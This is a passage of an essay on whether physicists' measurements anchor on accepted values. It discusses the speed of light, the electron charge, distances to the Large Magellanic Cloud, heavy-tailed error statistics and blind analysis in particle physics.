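Several of the experiments shared at least one mistake. To convert a measurement made in air to the speed in a vacuum, the experimenter has to correct for the effect of the air. For flickering or chopped light, the right correction uses the group index, which describes how fast the flicker travels and differs slightly from the index for the individual light waves. Michelson used the wrong index in the 1920s, which Aslakson says made his result 2 km/s too low, and Birge called the mistake "one of the most inexplicable errors" he had met. Anderson's and Hüttel's original values also needed a correction for the group index, which raised them from 299,764 and 299,768 km/s to the 299,771 km/s in the table.

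The correction made the four pre-war values in the table agree more closely. If the stated errors are standard deviations, four independent results would agree as closely as the corrected values only about 1% of the time. With the values that Anderson and Hüttel originally published, the figure is about 11%, which is unremarkable. The original values are the ones that resulted from the experimenters' own decisions about when to stop, so these four results are weaker evidence for the stopping rule than the corrected table suggests. The correction was right and moved the values closer to the truth, but it also moved them closer to the number Birge was recommending.

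Counting Anderson twice also exaggerates the agreement. His two measurements used the same method over the same distance, so they probably shared some systematic errors. Without his 1937 result, the corrected values would agree this closely about 5% of the time. Birge's claim covered eight results, but he had reworked some of the other four himself. According to Bokulich and Bocchi, he corrected Michelson's refractive index, removed a rounding error from Rosa and Dorsey's result and updated one of the quantities in their calculation. He had already published an opinion about the correct value before he compiled the eight results for his survey.

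The Kerr-cell experiments could also have shared a timing fault. In earlier designs, experimenters took readings at the peak of the voltage, and the exact moment of a peak is hard to determine. Bergstrand set two opposing voltages against each other and looked for the point where they cancelled, which is much easier to locate precisely. He also measured over several kilometres, while Anderson's distance was about 170 metres and Hüttel's about 80. Light covers 170 metres in 0.57 microseconds, so a timing error of 0.04 nanoseconds would have made Anderson's 1937 result 21 km/s too low. The same error over five kilometres would change the speed by less than 1 km/s.

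A fault of this kind would explain why Anderson and Hüttel agreed with each other, but not why they agreed with Pease and Pearson, who had no Kerr cell and aimed their light beams by eye. No known fault affects both methods. So anchoring remains a good explanation for that part of the agreement, though coincidence is possible with so few independent results.

Better instruments would not have removed the stopping rule either. Time's *Fastest Thing* reported that a new Harvard apparatus replaced the human eye with what was in effect a photoelectric cell. Such a device prevents an observer from seeing what he expects in a faint image, but he still has to decide when the apparatus is working properly. Blind analysis addresses this by hiding the result until he has decided.

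### Was the 1935 uncertainty too small?

One reply to Birge is that the jump looks dramatic only because he had set the uncertainty of the 1935 result too low. Most of Pease and Pearson's readings were close to 299,774, but some were far above or below it. Birge separated them mathematically into a narrow group of "good" observations and a broad group of "bad" ones, and took his uncertainty of ±6 from the good group alone. The original paper had given an average deviation of ±11, and Cohen and DuMond pointed out that the standard deviation of all the readings is ±13.3. The result missed the modern value by three standard deviations using Birge's figure, but by less than one and a half using Cohen and DuMond's.

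The broader figure seems more reasonable. Before the experiment was published, Time's *Inconstant Constant* reported unexplained variations of up to 12 miles per second (about 19 km/s), some in regular cycles of about two weeks and a year. An apparatus with variations that large could easily be wrong by 18.5 km/s, so an error estimate of 6 km/s seems optimistic. In 1944 the physicist N. Ernest Dorsey more cautiously recommended 299,773 ± 14 km/s, but according to Aslakson other physicists quoted Birge's value more often.

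This reply explains the size of the miss but not the agreement between experiments. If the 1935 error bar should have been twice as wide, the later results should have differed more from the 1935 one, on average, so their closeness is slightly harder to explain. Birge's small error bar may still have contributed to the anchoring. An experimenter who got 299,790 in 1937 would have been over three standard deviations from the recommended value of 299,776 ± 4, and might well have concluded that his apparatus was at fault. The same result would have looked acceptable against Dorsey's error bar of ±14.

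### After the jump

Some physicists adopted the new value later than others. Bearden and Watts, who surveyed the constants in 1951, recommended a speed between the old and new groups, and widened the uncertainty of Bergstrand's 1950 result from ±0.25 to ±2. In their next adjustment, DuMond and Cohen discarded all results from before Aslakson's. The measurements had jumped from the old value to the new one, but the recommended value changed more gradually because it was an average of old and new results.

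The new results also raised suspicion because they agreed so well. In 1951 John O'Keefe suggested that the clustering of speed-of-light values in any given decade might simply reflect a "human unwillingness to fly in the face of constituted authority". Aslakson thought there might be a lot of truth in this. The published values agreed closely regardless of how accurate the method was, and he suspected that some values that agreed less well had not been published.

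Some results that disagreed were published, though. In 1950 Bol published 299,789.3 ± 0.4 from a cavity resonator, well below the others, and later writers blamed a layer of silver sulphide on the inside of his cavity. Aslakson published 299,794.2 ± 1 in 1951 from an improved radar instrument. The stopping rule would predict the search for an explanation of Bol's result, but that search took place after publication, when other people could judge it. Because the accepted value was now right, any anchoring would have made results more accurate, so comparing them with the modern value can't detect it.

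### The electron charge after Millikan

Richard Feynman told the best-known story about anchoring in physics in a 1974 speech, which he later included in *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* Feynman said that Millikan's value for the electron's charge was too low, and that each value published after it was a little higher than the last until they settled at the right level. He said physicists looked for a reason why their number might be wrong when it was well above Millikan's, but "didn't look so hard" when it was close to his.

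Feynman gave no references. *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) collects the published values that its compiler could find, along with several reviews. The experiments, in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, are:

| Year | Experimenters | Method | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | Oil drop | 1.5920 ± 0.0030 |
| 1917 | Millikan | Oil drop | 1.5920 ± 0.0032 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-ray | 1.5924 ± 0.0023 |
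| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-ray | 1.5988 ± 0.0048 |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-ray | 1.6031 ± 0.0010 |
| 1935 | Bäcklin | X-ray | 1.6028 ± 0.0008 |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-ray | 1.6023 ± 0.0002 |
| 1935 | Söderman | X-ray | 1.6030 ± 0.0010 |
| 1936 | Kellström | Oil drop | 1.6071 ± 0.0037 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drop | 1.5850 ± 0.0027 |
| 1937 | von Friesen | Electron diffraction | 1.5998 ± 0.0017 |

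The modern value is 1.6022. From 1917 to 1931 each new value was higher than the one before, which may be the origin of the story. But there were only three increases. The first was tiny, and the other two, within three years, brought the published value slightly above the modern one by 1931. There was no upward trend after that. The two oil-drop values from 1936 are on opposite sides of the modern value, and the lower one is further from it than Millikan's was.

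The record looks much more like a plateau and a jump than a gradual climb. Millikan's error took about 15 years to come to light, but the list, which may be incomplete, has no new experiment between 1917 and 1928. A plateau can last a decade simply because nobody has published a better measurement.

The physics of the oil drop explains why repeating Millikan's experiment would not have helped. An experimenter first lets a charged drop fall and calculates its radius from its speed. The radius is proportional to the square root of the viscosity of air. The experimenter then turns on an electric field and works out the charge from the drag on the moving drop, which is proportional to the viscosity times the radius. The charge is therefore proportional to

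viscosity × √viscosity = viscosity^(3/2)

A value for the viscosity of air that is 0.4% too low makes the calculated electron charge 0.6% too low, which is about the size of Millikan's error. Anyone who repeated the experiment with his viscosity value would have got a similarly low charge, even if they had never heard of his result.

DuMond's *Pilgrims' Progress in Search of the Fundamental Constants* describes the X-ray method, which didn't need the viscosity of air. Physicists measured the wavelength of an X-ray with a finely ruled grating, then used the same X-ray to measure the spacing of the atoms in a crystal. From the spacing and the crystal's density, they calculated the mass of the crystal's repeating unit, and from that the number of atoms in a standard quantity of material (the Avogadro number). Chemists already knew how much electric charge went with that quantity, so dividing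 that charge by the Avogadro number gave the charge of one electron. The result was almost 0.6% higher than Millikan's.

Wadlund's 1928 result is therefore the best candidate for anchoring in the table. It comes from the X-ray method, so Millikan's viscosity value cannot explain it, yet it is almost identical to his electron charge and more than four standard errors below the modern one. It could still be an ordinary mistake that happened to fall near his result. *Measurements of the electron charge over time* finds only two experiments outside the oil-drop method that seem tied to Millikan's value, and the error bar of one of them includes the modern value, so there is very little evidence that a whole series of physicists anchored on his result.

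There is clearer evidence that the old value influenced a reviewer. When Birge compiled recommended constants in 1929, he rejected Bäcklin's higher value because he thought a pioneering experiment probably had unsuspected systematic errors, and because including it made the average "suspiciously high". He averaged Millikan's value with an X-ray result that agreed with it and got 1.5911, even lower than Millikan's. His worry about a new method was reasonable, and Bäcklin's error bar was wide. But Birge judged the result partly by how far it was from the accepted value, and Bäcklin's value was much closer to the truth.

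Feynman was also right that high values got extra scrutiny. Millikan defended his oil-drop value for years by arguing that X-rays measured the atomic spacing only near the surface of a crystal, where it might be different. DuMond, then a junior researcher in Millikan's department, ruled this out in a series of experiments with V. L. Bollman and others. In 1936 Millikan conceded to DuMond that the oil-drop value needed revising. The extra scrutiny took the form of an open argument over published results, and there is little sign that the X-ray experimenters quietly adjusted their numbers toward Millikan's.

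The recommended values that followed drifted slightly away from the modern value, the opposite of what Feynman's version suggests. Birge gave 1.6021 in 1936, another review gave 1.60194 in 1939, and DuMond and Cohen gave 1.60185 in 1951. The last was below the modern value by about 14 times its stated error.

### CP violation before and after 1973

The quantity |η₊₋| measures CP violation by comparing how readily long-lived and short-lived kaons decay into a pair of charged pions. Jeng reproduces a graph by the historian of physics Allan Franklin in which the results plateau until 1973 and then jump.

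In 1980 the Particle Data Group, which compiles particle data, repeated the old joke about the experimenter who fights the systematic errors until the answer agrees with previous experiments, and then publishes. The group thought the joke contained "a germ of truth" and added that people who average results are presumably not immune to this bias. It also warned that a result can be five standard deviations from the average of all earlier results and still be right.

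Shared inputs are a serious alternative in this case. The square of the quantity can be written as

|η₊₋|² = (B_L / B_S) × (τ_S / τ_L)

where B is the fraction of each kind of kaon that decays into the two pions and τ is its average lifetime. An experimenter who measures the decay fractions can take the lifetimes from other people's work. If several teams use the same wrong lifetime, their answers will all be wrong in the same direction, and will all move when someone corrects it. Because of the square, a lifetime that is 2% wrong shifts the result by about 1%. Franklin's graph can't distinguish this from anchoring, since it shows only the final values, and the size of the jump is no help because either cause could produce a large one.

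### Einstein, de Haas and Barnett

The g-factor measurements from 1915 followed a different pattern. After Barnett heard of Einstein and de Haas's value of 1.02, his own results dropped from 2.0 and 2.3 to between 1.1 and 1.4, further from the true value. De Haas did three more experiments in 1915 and 1923. According to Jeng, they gave 1.2, 1.11 and 1.55, while other groups were getting values closer to 2. Counting the original 1.02, de Haas's results rose unevenly. Of all these cases, his is the closest to the climb that Feynman described, but it consists of only four results from one man.

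A shared instrumental fault is unlikely to explain Barnett's change. Einstein and de Haas magnetised a piece of iron and measured how it turned, while Barnett turned the iron and measured how magnetic it became, so a fault in one apparatus had no obvious way to affect the other. Barnett's earlier results also show what he measured before he knew the other team's answer, a comparison that the speed-of-light record lacks.

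The comparison is imperfect because Barnett may have changed the apparatus for good reasons when he repeated his experiments, and those changes may have happened to lower the result. Einstein and de Haas also expected 1 because their model of the electron predicted it, and Barnett may have found the model as persuasive as their published measurement. Still, his is the only case of the four in which the same researcher measured the same quantity before and after learning of someone else's value, and his result fell by almost half.

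## Statistical tests across many measured quantities

Barnett's case is persuasive because historians know so much about it, but it concerns one physicist and one quantity. Researchers who run statistical tests can use thousands of published results, but they know very little about how anyone obtained them.

If researchers lean toward a value they already know, published results should scatter less than their reported uncertainties imply. Results from around the same time should also agree better than results from decades apart, because researchers working at the same time know the same accepted value.

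Small scatter is informative only to the extent that the error bars are accurate. For the ohm series that clustered around one, Jeng puts the chance of such close agreement at 1 in 200, assuming that the experimenters stated their errors correctly. The comparison over time is less sensitive to this problem. If everyone in a field states errors at half their real size, disagreements look twice as large as they should for both neighbouring and distant results, so a difference between the two groups remains visible. However, this comparison needs a long series of measurements, during which instruments change as well as accepted values.

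Anchoring also needs a number that researchers could have known at the time. *On the measurement of cosmological parameters* (2011) found that published values of some properties of the universe, such as its share of dark energy, agreed too well. It suggested that cautious cosmologists had overestimated their errors, but also considered confirmation bias. Measurements had already settled the dark-energy share fairly well by 2003, so later observers could have leaned toward that value, even if they worked too early to know the paper's reference values, which dated from 2011.

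### Bailey's comparison of pairs

Henrion and Fischhoff needed a modern value to compare old results with. In *Not Normal*, the physicist David Bailey avoided this by comparing results with each other. He took quantities with at least five measurements, formed every possible pair, and calculated the difference in units of the combined uncertainty:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results and u₁ and u₂ are their standard uncertainties. (The formula would work equally well for two benchmark scores.)

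The 1935 measurement of the speed of light was 299,774 ± 6 km/s, and Hüttel's 1940 measurement was 299,771 ± 10 km/s. Dividing their difference by their combined uncertainty gives z = 3 / √(6² + 10²), or about 0.26. The 1935 result and Bergstrand's 1950 value of 299,792.7 ± 0.25 km/s differ by 18.7 km/s, so z is 18.7 / 6.0, or about 3.1. If results are independent and their errors are normal and correctly stated, half of all z values should be below 0.67 and fewer than 5% should be above 2.

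Bailey's 41,000 measurements came from medical trials, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons between laboratories. He also analysed a small separate set of 320 measurements of seven physical constants. Large disagreements were far too common in all of them:

| Type of measurement | Pairs with z above 2 | Pairs with z above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Interlaboratory comparisons | 35% | 12% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
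| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Expected from a normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% |

Statisticians call this pattern heavy tails, and no single safety factor can correct it. In particle physics, error bars would have to be 1.4 times as wide to account for the share of pairs above 2, but 2.2 times as wide to account for the share above 5.

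In Bailey's explanation, researchers find mistakes by checking whether their results stay the same under different conditions. These checks usually reveal a large mistake unless it affects them all equally. In his model, the tails get lighter as researchers make more independent checks. The tails in the data are heavy enough to imply that researchers usually make only a few. One of the checks he lists is agreement with earlier data. If there are few others, a known value may strongly influence when a researcher stops looking for mistakes.

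The tails are evidence of overconfidence. Bailey's plot of the median z against the number of years between the two results is more relevant to anchoring. Pairs published close together agreed better than pairs published far apart in nuclear physics, particle physics and the physical constants, but not in medicine.

If physicists were once worse at estimating errors, that is probably not the main reason for this pattern. It could produce the pattern, because a pair published decades apart always includes an old result, but when Bailey kept only results from 2000 onwards, the tails of most data sets were no lighter.

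Shared methods would produce the time pattern that Bailey found in physics and the lack of one in medicine, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that physicists follow each other and medical researchers don't. Medical researchers have expectations too. Uncertainties in nuclear and particle physics halve about every 15 years as the technology improves, so two experiments from the same decade are likely to share instruments and corrections that experiments 30 years apart do not. Medical trials use more stable methods, and a new trial is typically less precise than the best earlier one. Two trials may therefore share much the same method however many years apart they are.

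### Laboratories that do not know the answer

In an interlaboratory comparison, several laboratories measure the same thing and report their results separately. An organiser might divide an archaeological sample among them for carbon dating, or send the same mass standard to each. No laboratory knows the expected value or the others' results, so none can keep looking for errors until its result matches an accepted number.

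These laboratories disagreed by more than two combined uncertainties in 35% of pairs, about twice the rate in nuclear or particle physics. One would expect this difference if knowing earlier values normally brings results closer together, and Bailey thinks physics would probably have heavier tails without expectation bias. But the comparison is rough, because the interlaboratory data include commercial laboratories and subjects as different as toxicology and the genetic contamination of food.

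The physical constants are more closely matched by "key comparisons", in which national laboratories measure important standards. In the key comparisons, 23% of pairs had a z above 2 and 6.2% had one above 5. The figures for the constants, whose earlier values every experimenter could look up, were almost the same, at 22% and 7.8%. This gives no sign that knowing the accepted value reduces disagreement overall. It does not rule out an effect over short periods, because the measurements of constants span decades, while the key comparisons happen almost at once.

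Extra scrutiny of surprising results removes real errors, but researchers can recognize a surprising result only if they know roughly what value to expect. In a comparison of radioactivity in water, one laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram when the true value was about 31. Anyone who knew the approximate value would have caught the mistake. In another case, physicists announced six-standard-deviation evidence that neutrinos travel faster than light, then withdrew the claim before formal publication.

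Shared methods can produce close agreement without any known value. When Bailey looked only at physical standards measured by six leading national laboratories, the tails were much lighter than in any of his main data sets. He attributes this to the care these laboratories take to share methods and compare results regularly. The same six did no better than others at chemical analysis. Laboratories that share a method can also all be wrong in the same way. During work on a new definition of the kilogram, a technique based on counting silicon atoms gave results inconsistent with earlier measurements from watt balances, which weigh objects against an electromagnetic force.

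### Distances to the Large Magellanic Cloud

Bailey's data cover thousands of quantities but contain no event that might have anchored all researchers at once. The Hubble team's adoption in 2001 of a distance modulus of 18.50 ± 0.10 for the Large Magellanic Cloud was such an event. A difference of 0.1 in distance modulus is about 5% in distance.

Schaefer found that later results were closer to 18.50 than their error bars implied. Thirty of the 31 were within 0.10 of it, compared with 46% of the results in an earlier compilation from 1997 to 2000.

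The usual chi-square test squares each result's distance from 18.50, measured in its own error bars, and adds up the squares. The total should be about 31. Schaefer got 20.3, which is only mildly surprising, but three results contributed 14.0 of it. A few outliers with understated error bars can raise the total enough to hide a cluster. He therefore used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of distances with the expected one and gives outliers little weight. The test gave a probability of 0.0023 for a mismatch this large.

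Schaefer argued that a bandwagon effect was the best explanation. Researchers can choose among several reasonable corrections and cuts to the data, and most of the papers compared their result with earlier ones, so the researchers knew how closely they agreed. Someone with a discrepant result might also delay submitting it or face a tougher referee. The timing also fits, since the typical distance from 18.50 fell from 1.24 error bars in 1997–1999 to 0.43 in 2003–2007, with the change around 2002.

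He also used the Small Magellanic Cloud as a control, because astronomers measure its distance by largely the same methods but the Hubble team had not included it in its consensus. If better methods had caused the clustering, the results for this galaxy should have clustered too. They did not. Their typical deviation was 1.0 error bars before 2000 and 1.2 after 2002, though the later figure rests on only five measurements.

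### The case for shared data

*Clustering of Local Group distances*, by Richard de Grijs, James Wicker and Giuseppe Bono, collects 233 distances published from 1990 to 2013 and looks for data and calibrations they share. Of the 37 Cepheid-based distances from 2001 to 2009, 22 used the same large sample of stars from the Polish sky survey OGLE II, and many also used the same distances to nearby Cepheids for calibration. Seven of 18 papers on RR Lyrae stars, another kind of pulsating star, relied on one team's sample.

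This contradicts Schaefer's finding of little overlap. The two sides counted papers from different periods and disagreed about what makes papers independent. Astronomers calculate a Cepheid distance by comparing how bright the stars look with how bright they really are. Schaefer emphasised that the papers calibrated the real brightness in many different ways. De Grijs and colleagues emphasised the common observations and found that the calibrations overlapped too. Common observations alone would remove only part of the scatter, because distances based on different calibrations should still differ.

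The dispute over timing is also unsettled. Schaefer ruled out OGLE and the star distances from the Hipparcos satellite because both were available before 2000. De Grijs and colleagues reply that OGLE II released its Cepheid data in a convenient form in 1999, and that papers would take another 18 months to two years to appear. On that schedule, the change would be expected at about the time the Hubble team published, so the timing does not support one explanation over the other.

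Two of their other objections are weaker than they look. They point out that most of the error bars leave out systematic errors, but this makes the bars too small, which should make the results look too scattered. They also object that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test requires independent results. It does, but a surprising test result then means that either the results weren't independent or the error bars were wrong, and Schaefer had considered both. The disagreement is about how the results came to depend on each other.

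De Grijs and colleagues do not rule out some publication bias after 2001. They call the earlier split between "short" distances near 18.3 and "long" ones near 18.6 a typical example of such bias. So the wide scatter of the 1990s, which Schaefer used as his baseline, may itself have come from two groups of astronomers with different expectations.

### What later distances imply

Pietrzyński, Graczyk and colleagues (2019), in *A distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud*, used a different method. They studied 20 pairs of stars that regularly eclipse each other, and used the eclipses to work out the stars' actual sizes. They estimated the stars' apparent sizes from their brightness and colour, then calculated the distance by comparing the two. The result was 18.477, with a statistical error of 0.004 and a systematic error of 0.026. *The Local Distance Network* (2025), a consensus report on the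 expansion rate of the universe, still uses this value. Martínez-Vázquez, Mullen and colleagues (2026), in *New Optical and Mid-Infrared RR Lyrae Period-Luminosity-Metallicity Relations for Precision Distances*, got 18.47 from RR Lyrae stars, using calibration distances that did not depend on the eclipsing stars.

The 2001 consensus therefore put the distance about 1% too high, well within its stated error. De Grijs and colleagues showed overlap mainly among papers that used the same type of star, and that overlap doesn't explain why different types of star gave similar distances. Since 18.50 was nearly right, the methods could have agreed simply because they were accurate. Agreement on a badly wrong value would have needed some common influence, as with the four methods behind Birge's value for the speed of light.

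However, accuracy doesn't explain why the results agreed so much better than their error bars implied. If the stated errors were realistic and independent, the results should have scattered widely around the true value. The later distances therefore show that any bandwagon effect did little harm, but they don't rule one out. The most likely explanation is a mixture of shared data, reasonably good methods and some pull toward 18.50, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

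Later results do not always stay close to an official value. The International Astronomical Union recommended a distance to the centre of the Milky Way of 10 kiloparsecs in 1964 and 8.5 in 1986. The *Clustering of Local Group distances* paper on the Galactic Center reports that most recent results are below 8.5, and recommends 8.3. However, many individual measurements have uncertainties larger than the gap between 8.3 and 8.5, so a modest bias toward 8.5 would be hard to detect.

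### Too much scatter and too little

Overconfidence makes results scatter more than their error bars imply, and anchoring makes them scatter less, so it may seem that physicists cannot suffer from both.

The formula mostly explains why one set of measurements appears to have both too many outlying results and too few. Crandall and Ratra (2015), in *Non-Gaussian Error Distributions of LMC Distance Moduli Measurements*, analysed 232 distances from the de Grijs collection. Only 11 should have been at least two standard deviations from the central value, but 42 were that far from the weighted mean and seven were that far from the median. Both central values were 18.49, but Crandall and Ratra combined the uncertainty of the central value with that of each result, and the median's uncertainty was about 40 times larger. For example, a result of 18.65 ± 0.05 is 3.2 standard deviations from the weighted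 mean. It is only 0.16 / √(0.05² + 0.13²), or 1.1, from the median, whose uncertainty is about 0.13. Much of the narrowness of the distribution around the median comes from this larger denominator, though Crandall and Ratra suggest correlated measurements or publication bias as explanations.

Results can really be too scattered and too close at once if part of the error is common to a whole period. Write each result as

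x = a + b + e

where a is the true value, b is an error shared by all the results of one period, and e is the experiment's own error. Suppose that physicists state an uncertainty of 1 unit, that e has a standard deviation of 0.6, and that b has a standard deviation of 2 and changes from one period to the next.

For two results from the same period, b cancels out, and their difference has a standard deviation of √(0.6² + 0.6²), or 0.85. The stated uncertainties imply √2, or 1.41, so the results agree too well. For two results from different periods, the standard deviation is √(2 × 0.6² + 2 × 2²), or about 2.95, more than twice what the uncertainties imply. About 26% of the 98% intervals would miss the true value, so the surprise index would also be high.

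The speed of light followed this pattern. The four results from 1935 to 1941 make six pairs, and z is below 0.3 in every pair. Even with the values that Anderson and Hüttel published before the group-index correction, every z stays below 0.67, the level that half should exceed. But when the same four results are compared with Bergstrand's 1950 result, z ranges from 1.2 to 3.1. Judged by the four earlier results alone, the error bars would have seemed too wide, but they were too narrow.

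Anchoring can therefore contribute to overconfidence. Close agreement between new results makes a small uncertainty look justified, even if the results agree because they share an error. *Testing General Relativity on the Scales of Cosmology* describes a reluctance to stray more than one or two standard deviations from the generally accepted value, and illustrates it with the handbook values of physical constants. This would keep each new result compatible with the last, but several such shifts in the same direction could move the accepted value far outside its original error bars.

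### Expectation or shared methods

The equation and the published numbers are the same whether the shared error b comes from an accepted value or from shared methods.

The same difficulty appears in Bailey's z, which assumes that the two errors are independent. If they are not, the correct formula is

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂² − 2 cov)

where cov, the covariance, measures how far the two errors vary together. If two results have equal uncertainties and share half their variance, the simple formula makes z about 30% too small. A test can reveal that the covariance isn't zero, but the covariance is a single number and carries no information about its cause.

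The 2026 RR Lyrae study contains a small example of agreement from shared data. Martínez-Vázquez and colleagues calculated the distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud in six ways and got values from 18.42 to 18.48, although each had a statistical error of 0.08 to 0.10. They explain that the estimates were not independent, because they used only three bands of light and some relied on the same assumption about the stars' chemical composition. If six teams had published these values over several years, the series would have looked much like the one that worried Schaefer.

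Extra information can make one cause more likely. If unrelated methods all err in the same direction, as in Birge's eight results, a shared instrument is a less plausible explanation. A control such as the Small Magellanic Cloud also helps if it has enough measurements. But all these checks depend on finding cases where expectations and methods happened to differ. In interlaboratory comparisons, the laboratories share methods but do not know the expected value. Even these comparisons do not show what the same laboratories would have reported if they had known it.

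## Experiments that hide or reveal the expected result

Published results show whether measurements agree, but not what researchers would have reported without knowing the accepted value. Testing that requires changing what the researchers know and keeping everything else the same. If a team analyses the same data once knowing the expected answer and once without knowing it, a fault in the shared apparatus or tables of constants would shift both results equally. Any difference between the results must then come from what the team knew or from chance.

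Physicists usually hide the expected result, while psychologists more often give different numbers to different groups, which lets them measure how strongly the numbers influence people's answers.

### The search for free quarks

Quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, have charges of one-third or two-thirds of the electron's charge, e. They seem to exist only in combinations whose charges add up to whole multiples of e, so nobody expects to see fractional charges on ordinary objects. In the 1970s William Fairbank's group at Stanford looked for exceptions on small niobium balls. They levitated each ball in an oscillating electric field and calculated its charge from how far the ball oscillated.

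In *Evidence for the Existence of Fractional Charge on Matter* (1977), LaRue, Fairbank and Hebard reported charges of +0.337 ± 0.009, −0.001 ± 0.025 and −0.331 ± 0.070 e for three balls heated on tungsten. Five balls heated on niobium had charges near zero. By 1981 the group had reported 39 measurements, 14 of which matched the fractional charge of a quark.

Other laboratories found no free quarks. The group had to make many decisions to calculate a charge from the raw readings, such as whether to accept a run and which corrections to apply. According to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020), the group made these decisions while looking at the resulting charge. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested that the computer add a secret random number to each charge and that the group subtract it only after making every decision. If the secret number is 0.21,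 a ball with a calculated charge of 0.33 appears as 0.54. A physicist considering a correction that lowers this to 0.50 can't tell whether it brings the charge closer to one-third.

Jeng reports that when the group recalculated its charges this way, it got +0.189 ± 0.02 and +0.253 ± 0.02, about seven and four standard errors from one-third. The group published no further results.

The new charges don't fit ordinary matter either, since both are more than nine standard errors from zero. The experiment evidently had a systematic error that its error bars did not cover. Hiding the answer didn't correct that error, but it did keep the group from preferring the runs and corrections that led to one-third. Two blind values are not many, and a group that repeats a complex calculation may also change it for good reasons. Still, it would be quite a coincidence if the agreement had disappeared for some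 other reason just when the group could no longer see the answer. The value of one-third came from a theory, though, rather than from an earlier measurement.

### How physicists hide the answer

Klein and Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* describes an early example of blinding, Frank Dunnington's 1932 measurement of the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on an angle of about 340° in the apparatus. Dunnington asked his machinist to build something close to that angle, and measured it accurately only after finishing the analysis. He warned that it was easy to "unconsciously work toward a certain value", for instance by looking for corrections that shift the result in the desired direction. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) dates the first blind analysis in particle physics to a later suggestion by Alvarez.

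A modern experiment called KTeV hid its answer in software. It was measuring a tiny difference in the decays of kaons, and two earlier experiments disagreed about it by roughly 2.5 standard deviations, so the physicists could easily have had a favourite. Their program displayed

hidden value = (+1 or −1) × measured value + C

where the computer chose the sign and the constant C at random and kept both secret. C was typically around 60 × 10⁻⁴, and the team was aiming for a precision of 1 to 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the displayed number revealed very little. The secret sign concealed whether a correction had raised or lowered the result. The team had to remove the sign early to study its systematic errors, but it did not learn C until a week before it announced the result.

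An offset does not work when the result depends on a count of events, because anyone can count them. The team at the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory, which measured neutrinos from the Sun, wanted its second measurement to be independent of its published first one. It therefore mixed in an unknown number of neutrons from cosmic rays, which looked almost the same as the signal, and removed an unknown fraction of all the events, between 20% and 40%. The first measurement had given 5.09 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, and the blind second measurement gave 4.90 million.

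Dividing the difference by the combined uncertainty gives a z of about 0.27, almost the same as for the 1935 and 1940 measurements of the speed of light. The neutrino team, however, could not have steered its result toward the earlier one. Both neutrino measurements used the same detector, so a shared systematic error could still explain the agreement.

Physicists searching for rare events hide part of the data from themselves. Around 1990, a team at Brookhaven National Laboratory looked for a kaon decay that the standard theory of particle physics did not predict. The team marked out the region of a graph where such decays would appear, fixed its rules for selecting events before looking inside, and then found the region empty.

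Hiding the data matters because selection rules are easy to tune. Klein and Roodman imagine 2,500 background events and ten rules that should each keep 90% of them, which together leave about 872. If a physicist chooses rules that each happen to keep 1% more than they should, about 963 events remain. The excess of 91 is about three times the expected random variation (√872, or about 30), enough for particle physicists to call it evidence for a new effect. Klein and Roodman add that finding ten such rules would take some work.

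Franklin (1998), in *Selectivity and the Production of Experimental Results*, describes a case in which several experiments on collisions between heavy atoms had found signs of a new particle. The EPOS II group tuned its selection rules on half of its data and got a peak of five standard deviations. When it applied the same rules to the other half, it found no peak.

### What blind analysis leaves open

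Blind analysis had become widespread in parts of nuclear and particle physics by the early 2000s (MacCoun and Perlmutter, *Blind analysis*, 2015). Perlmutter, a cosmologist, had used it with colleagues since 2003 to measure supernovae. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) reports that many or most analyses in particle physics are blind. In the search for the Higgs boson, physicists had to fix their methods and get them approved before unblinding all parts of the analysis together (*Twenty Years of Searching for the Higgs Boson*, 2014). MacCoun, a psychologist, told Stanford News (2015) that these fields were not especially prone to bias, and that their scientists had just happened to notice the problem and decided to address it.

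The evidence that open analyses were biased is mostly indirect. Klein and Roodman compared measurements of four quantities, including the neutron lifetime, with the average published before each measurement and with the 2004 average. The measurements were typically about 1.3 error bars from the earlier average and 1.7 from the later one. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but Klein and Roodman point out that shared techniques could too. They also note that they selected the four quantities themselves.

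Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* gives another example, a set of B-meson lifetime measurements. They agreed so closely that chance alone would produce worse agreement 98.5% of the time. Overestimated uncertainties could also explain the close agreement. A better test would have some teams analyze the data blind and others analyze the same data openly. MacCoun and Perlmutter want researchers to treat the value of blinding as an empirical question, and they call for grants to test it.

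Roodman also argues that agreement with earlier measurements gives no real information about whether an analysis is internally correct. This is a little too strong, because even an approximate known value can expose a gross mistake. A secret offset of moderate size hides the small differences a physicist might be tempted to work on, but a result thousands of times too large would still stand out.

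Blind analysis does not prevent other kinds of error. Someone who measures with a warm steel rule gets a reading that is too short whether or not the answer is hidden. Physicists also can't easily use blind analysis when they select events by eye, and it may make them miss something unexpected. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist who was looking for a rare decay of the pion. An earlier experiment had found that it happened in fewer than one in a million decays, so his team concentrated on reducing background. Then another laboratory saw it at about one in ten thousand. When he checked, he found the signal, which he could have seen on the first day. *Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* notes that BaBar, an early and enthusiastic adopter of blinding, discovered one of its new particles in an analysis that was not blind.

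Another objection is that blinding takes longer. Some scientists feel they are wasting their time looking at fake data, according to Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts*.

The hardest case is a mistake found after unblinding. Klein and Roodman see no reason to publish a result that the team knows is wrong. But a team that looks for mistakes only when it dislikes the unblinded answer is again following Birge's stopping rule. MacCoun and Perlmutter therefore ask researchers to label any analysis done after unblinding "post-blind".

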